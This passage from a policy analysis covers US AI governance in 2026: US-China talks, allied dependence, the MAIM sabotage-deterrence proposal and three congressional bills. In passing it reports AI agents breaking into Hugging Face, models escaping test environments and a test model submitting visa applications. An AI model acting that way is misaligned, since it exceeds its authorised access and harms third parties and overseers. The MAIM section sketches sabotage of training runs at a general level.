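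The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not fully agree on what to call the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had settled on "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

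Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" without settling on a definition of superintelligence (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). BIS's rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect the same day. The controls evidently did not stop the talks, but they may have limited what either side was willing to offer.

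Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But as reported, none of the new commitments limits AI training or provides for inspections.

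The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the U.S. and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Telling the other side that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack could prevent retaliation. But EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

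A hotline's usefulness also depends on what each government knows. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and even then American law did not clearly require it to tell the government. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead, the Chinese government might have discovered the intrusion before the US government knew about it.

### Allies after the June order

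When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, customers in allied countries lost access without notice. CEPA reported that the order angered Europeans and concluded that governments relying on American frontier AI were vulnerable to American foreign policy. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight. The partial exemption two weeks later benefited American institutions, while foreign customers had to wait until July.

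Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, think this dependence is becoming a security problem. Defenders increasingly need strong models to find and repair weaknesses, while attackers can abuse ordinary commercial accounts or run open-weight models whatever Washington decides. A country could therefore lose its best defences while its enemies lost little. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as mostly a future one, since basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins.

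Satellite navigation is a historical parallel for these tools. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. The European Union hopes to fund four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, while Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has about 550,000. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing, and domestic data centres that can run open-weight models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American controls meant to hold China back may push allies towards it. A ministry with its own copy of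 a model could not be cut off from it, but nobody could recall that copy if testers later found a dangerous fault.

The United States also needs these allies. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies supply essential parts of the chip industry, and Belfield's treaty would depend on their governments. These governments may be less willing to help enforce American controls if they expect to become targets themselves.

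Cooperation between testers held up better. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to share information, exchange staff and test at least one public model together. CEPA notes that both governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and on 23 July their institutes published the joint assessment of Kimi K3. This cooperation shows that security agencies can coordinate across a border, and Chinese testers could also use the published method. But the two countries are close intelligence allies, and their partnership did not keep Fable 5 available to British customers.

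### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals will trust one another enough for a treaty, and propose relying on threats instead. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

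They imagine an escalation ladder:

1. Spies collect information from developers' devices, messages and buildings.
2. Saboteurs quietly damage training runs, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. A country could try to protect a data centre by burying it, but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders could still damage the project.

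The standoff would need some cooperation to stay stable. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another, build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear exchange. The threat of sabotage would also give each country a reason to accept inspections, since these could show that a data centre was only serving ordinary customers.

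One objection is that there is no clear threshold at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project could become dangerous gradually, inside a building that looks like any other data centre. A rival might attack an ordinary business or wait until it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary businesses, perhaps using AI inspectors that examine a company's code and report only whether it is breaking the rules. They admit that such inspectors are speculative. Inspections would also require much of the trust that the proposal was meant to do without.

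Sabotage could cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because corrupting training data to weaken a model might make it misaligned instead. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because the victim may mistake it for a software fault and start again.

The proposal is also in some tension with model-weight security. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but deterrence requires that rival states can still spy on a project and disable it. A developer that reached RAND's highest security level might unsettle a rival state as much as a new missile defence would.

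MAIM is more plausible against a deliberate bid for dominance than against carelessness. A rival can threaten only projects it knows about, and its threats won't make a developer notice a fault in its own model.

### Missiles and machine tools in 1987

The Cold War offers a test of whether a country can restrict a rival's access to technology and still negotiate with it. Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1987 it became public that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken these controls by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The US Senate voted overwhelmingly to ban Toshiba's products.

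In December 1987, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished their countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country. Strict export controls therefore did not rule out an agreement with intrusive inspections, even when the public was angry about smuggling.

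However, the Soviet Union took a long time to accept on-site inspections. Belfield recalls that its objections had blocked earlier agreements, and that the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The 1987 treaty had its own inspectors and did not use CoCom's records.

The missile negotiators had an easier task in one respect, because Moscow could declare the missiles counted under the treaty without revealing how it got the machine tools and computers that CoCom restricted. An AI treaty would require counting the same chips that the United States is trying to keep from China. If Beijing declared its smuggled Nvidia servers, it would give BIS a list of supply routes to close. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls, and China would have to believe that promise.

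## Do these tools reduce the need for dedicated governance?

Congress can regulate American AI developers without waiting for a treaty. The need for a new law depends on how much risk the national-security tools already remove and how the law would work alongside them. It would add little if officials already do most of what it would require, but it could add a great deal if they mainly lack the authority to act on what they find. The tools could therefore remove little risk today and still make a later law far more effective.

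### How much risk remains?

A simple model divides the total risk of an AI catastrophe into 100 points and gives each hazard a share. Coverage here means the fraction of a hazard that the tools prevent. The remaining risk is then:

remaining risk = sum over all hazards of share × (1 − coverage)

The figures below are invented, because nobody has measured either the shares or the coverage:

| Hazard | Share | Coverage | Points removed | Points remaining |
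|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Misalignment | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Racing | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 28 | 72 |

The tools remove 28 points, and misalignment makes up half of what remains. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might instead give misuse 70 points, misalignment 20 and racing 10. With the same coverage, the tools would remove 44 points (42 + 2 + 0), and misuse would make up half of the remaining 56. So two people can agree on how well each tool works and still disagree about how much of the total risk the tools remove.

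The two sets of shares also lead to different priorities. Suppose a new measure could catch a quarter of what the present tools miss in either misuse or misalignment. With the shares in the table, it would remove 4 points if applied to misuse and 9 if applied to misalignment. With the other shares, it would remove 7 points if applied to misuse and 4.5 if applied to misalignment.

This calculation does not depend on how much a government already spends on AI security. A large budget for chip controls may be worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce the 36 points of misalignment. Even perfect tools against misuse would leave 56 of the original 100 points. Existing spending, even in the hundreds of millions, is therefore a poor argument against inspecting training runs.

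The model leaves out several things, including the possibility that a tool aimed at one hazard makes another worse. If export controls and talk of dominance made racing 50% more dangerous, its 20 points would become 30, and the tools would remove 18 points overall instead of 28. The tools would do more harm than good only if racing rose above 48 points. Critics who think the tools are harmful on balance would therefore have to show a large increase in the danger from racing, though a smaller increase would be enough if the tools prevented less misuse than the table assumes.

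The hazards also overlap. Racing is dangerous mainly because it makes developers careless about misalignment and misuse. Coverage changes over time, and it falls when open-weight models catch up with closed ones or when a new model is better than the last at escaping a test environment.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with tea and coffee. They call them complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with a printer and ink. A national-security tool can be a substitute for a new law on one hazard and a complement to it on another. Here is another invented example, using the shares in the first table:

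| | Tools alone | Law alone | Both together | What the law adds to the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a law that licenses releases | 24 | 20 | 28 | 4 |
| Misalignment: a law that requires inspection of training | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 |

The licensing law would mostly stop people whom the tools already stop, so it would remove only 4 more points once the tools exist. The inspection law would remove only 8 points by itself because its inspectors would be new to the work. With experienced testers and secure buildings already in place, it would remove 16.

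If the real figures are close to these, the tools weaken the case for new rules on misuse and strengthen it for new rules on misalignment. Experienced testers could make an inspection law more effective, but Congress would have to pass one first, and people disagree about whether the tools make that more or less likely.

### The crowding-out argument

Politicians have limited time, and a government that blocks chip sales and tests models in secret appears to be dealing with AI. A senator who hears that the NSA examines frontier models may assume that it tests them for misalignment, when its benchmark measures hacking ability.

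Discretionary power can also take the place of public standards. An administration that can get its way with a phone call or a letter has little reason to ask Congress for a law with criteria, deadlines and hearings. Large companies on good terms with the administration may prefer the informal arrangement too. Secrecy may also hide gaps in oversight. For example, voters can't object that the threshold for a dangerous model is too high if that threshold is classified.

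The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that the tools did not make officials complacent. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. Until then, the administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months and had mainly tried to override state AI safety laws. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) likewise sees the two presidential directives of June as a more "custodial" approach. Alarm about security appears to have made Washington more willing to consider other AI risks.

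In response to the summer's escapes, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, which go beyond what the tools provide. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), welcomes the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward but says they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

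Three months earlier, in ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the group's president, Brad Carson, had praised NSPM-11's attention to technical staff, secure computing and testing facilities. ARI, at least, supported these national-security tools and still asked for a law.

There is better evidence that government discretion has replaced standards. The government held back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June through what amounted to an informal licence, and the framework for reviewing later models is still secret. Companies have adapted to this system even though Congress never voted for it.

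The worry about secrecy is hard to test, because a well-hidden gap leaves no evidence. But the public learned much of what it knows about the summer's escapes from the companies, not from government testers. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet, there would probably have been less pressure for a law.

A weak law could crowd out a strong one in the same way. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could forestall stronger regulation and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick did not have to go to court to send his letter in June. But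 the letter's legal basis was doubtful, so a narrower power that judges would uphold might be more useful in a dispute. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft on state laws.

### The stepping-stone argument

A regulator needs people who can interpret a model's test results, secure facilities for them to work in, legal authority, and companies that are used to answering its questions. Supporters of national-security AI tools argue that the tools are already producing all of this, so a future law could take effect sooner.

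Some of the staff and facilities have come from concern about cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (EO 14409) told the government's personnel office to recruit more cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. It also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Those specialists could later investigate how an AI agent broke into a company, although they would need other training to work out why it did so.

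The drafts before Congress are the best evidence that existing institutions are shaping new law, because several of them build on the government's testing centre. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the centre into law, requiring the Commerce Department to establish it as the Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a broad proposal from June, would also write the centre into law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The GAAIA draft would give the centre a director and have it write voluntary standards on matters such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Without the centre, the drafters would have had to design an agency from scratch.

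Existing institutions can also limit what a law achieves if they are too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed requirement to make the release of a frontier model conditional on an assessment "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the testing centre, had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If five frontier developers each put one new model into internal use every month, a law covering internal deployment would require 60 evaluations a year.

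Agencies may also bring bad habits to safety regulation. For example, officials who have spent years working with classified benchmarks may run a regulator with the same secrecy.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, is one of three vice chairs. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. By that count, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

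Although intelligence and defence officials run it, the task force has dealt with misalignment from the start. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity. This is good evidence for the stepping-stone argument, because security officials have started working on a hazard that involves no adversary.

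The task force has not yet turned this work into rules. It did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The task force relies on an accord that Trump and six companies signed in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It includes SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

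The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
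| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by a committee of independent directors |

The auditors could help detect misalignment during training and internal deployment, which the four tools mostly miss. They build on the voluntary relationships the government developed through pre-release testing. But the commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit and leave open whether an auditor must see unreleased models. Each company will write its own standards for the auditor to check, and these are not due until a month after it hires the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already give outside assessors considerable access, so the commitments may change more at the other four companies.

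Michael is also building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. It would be a useful addition to the voluntary practices on misbehaving agents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October. The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". However, Michael wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. A developer might hesitate to report its models' faults frankly to an official who could use that information in a contract dispute. A law could reduce this problem by directing reports to a civilian office and restricting how other agencies use them.

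According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such bodies can work, as FINRA does in policing American stockbrokers, but FINRA operates under federal law and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body without that backing could not compel developers to join. It would also give Congress a reason to wait and see how self-regulation turned out, as in the crowding-out argument.

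### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Uncovered task it would reach | Existing tool it builds on | Who examines the models |
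|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Detecting misalignment in internal models, mainly through reports | Model-weight security, and the emergency use of export controls | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Correcting misalignment before a model's release | Voluntary testing before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Detecting misalignment before internal deployment, and restraining racing | CAISI's testing | Government evaluators inside the companies |

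Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Obernolte, the lead Republican, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

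The July version shows how such a law could cover what happens inside a developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control. Unlike California's law, the summary doesn't make death or injury a condition for reporting a loss of control. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, publish a plan that covers the security of their weights, and pay for a yearly audit. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

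The July version also contains an emergency power that is much better designed than the June order against Anthropic. The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the order would bind American staff as well as foreigners. The secretary would have to give reasons and state what the developer must do to get the order lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing.

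The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds. In that respect, the bill would replace an improvised use of export controls with a public procedure. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might get the models, and a future secretary could argue that this risk is a different ground.

The July version has weaknesses too. It would judge a developer's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could excuse a very dangerous model if the developer promised large enough benefits. The regulator could raise the computing threshold but apparently not lower it as training becomes more efficient. This version also gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points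 out that a single line in the definitions creates this position, although the main rules are due within 180 days.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The bill would thus directly address the worry about discretion by giving existing practice a basis in law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require this of every company, not only of volunteers.

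Approval before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that the developer already uses internally. OpenAI never planned to release the main model that broke into Hugging Face, so it would not have applied for a release licence.

Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released the **SAFE AI** discussion draft in early December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have been able to claim damages from OpenAI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while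 their models "break out of test environments".

The Institute for Security and Technology observes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments might also be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors. But CAISI would need many more staff, and they would have to learn to study how a model behaves during training, not just how well it can hack.

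SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses racing. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved in the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The limits could apply to every American frontier developer at once, so a cautious company would not have to slow down alone.

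This power would also complement chip export controls, because CAISI could make American developers use their lead over China to slow down. But none of the three bills would provide the international coordination needed to slow Chinese developers as well.

The draft's main drawback is its timetable. The Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, by which time OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. Existing staff and test facilities would be a good reason to shorten that delay.

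Congress is unlikely to pass any of the bills in their present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
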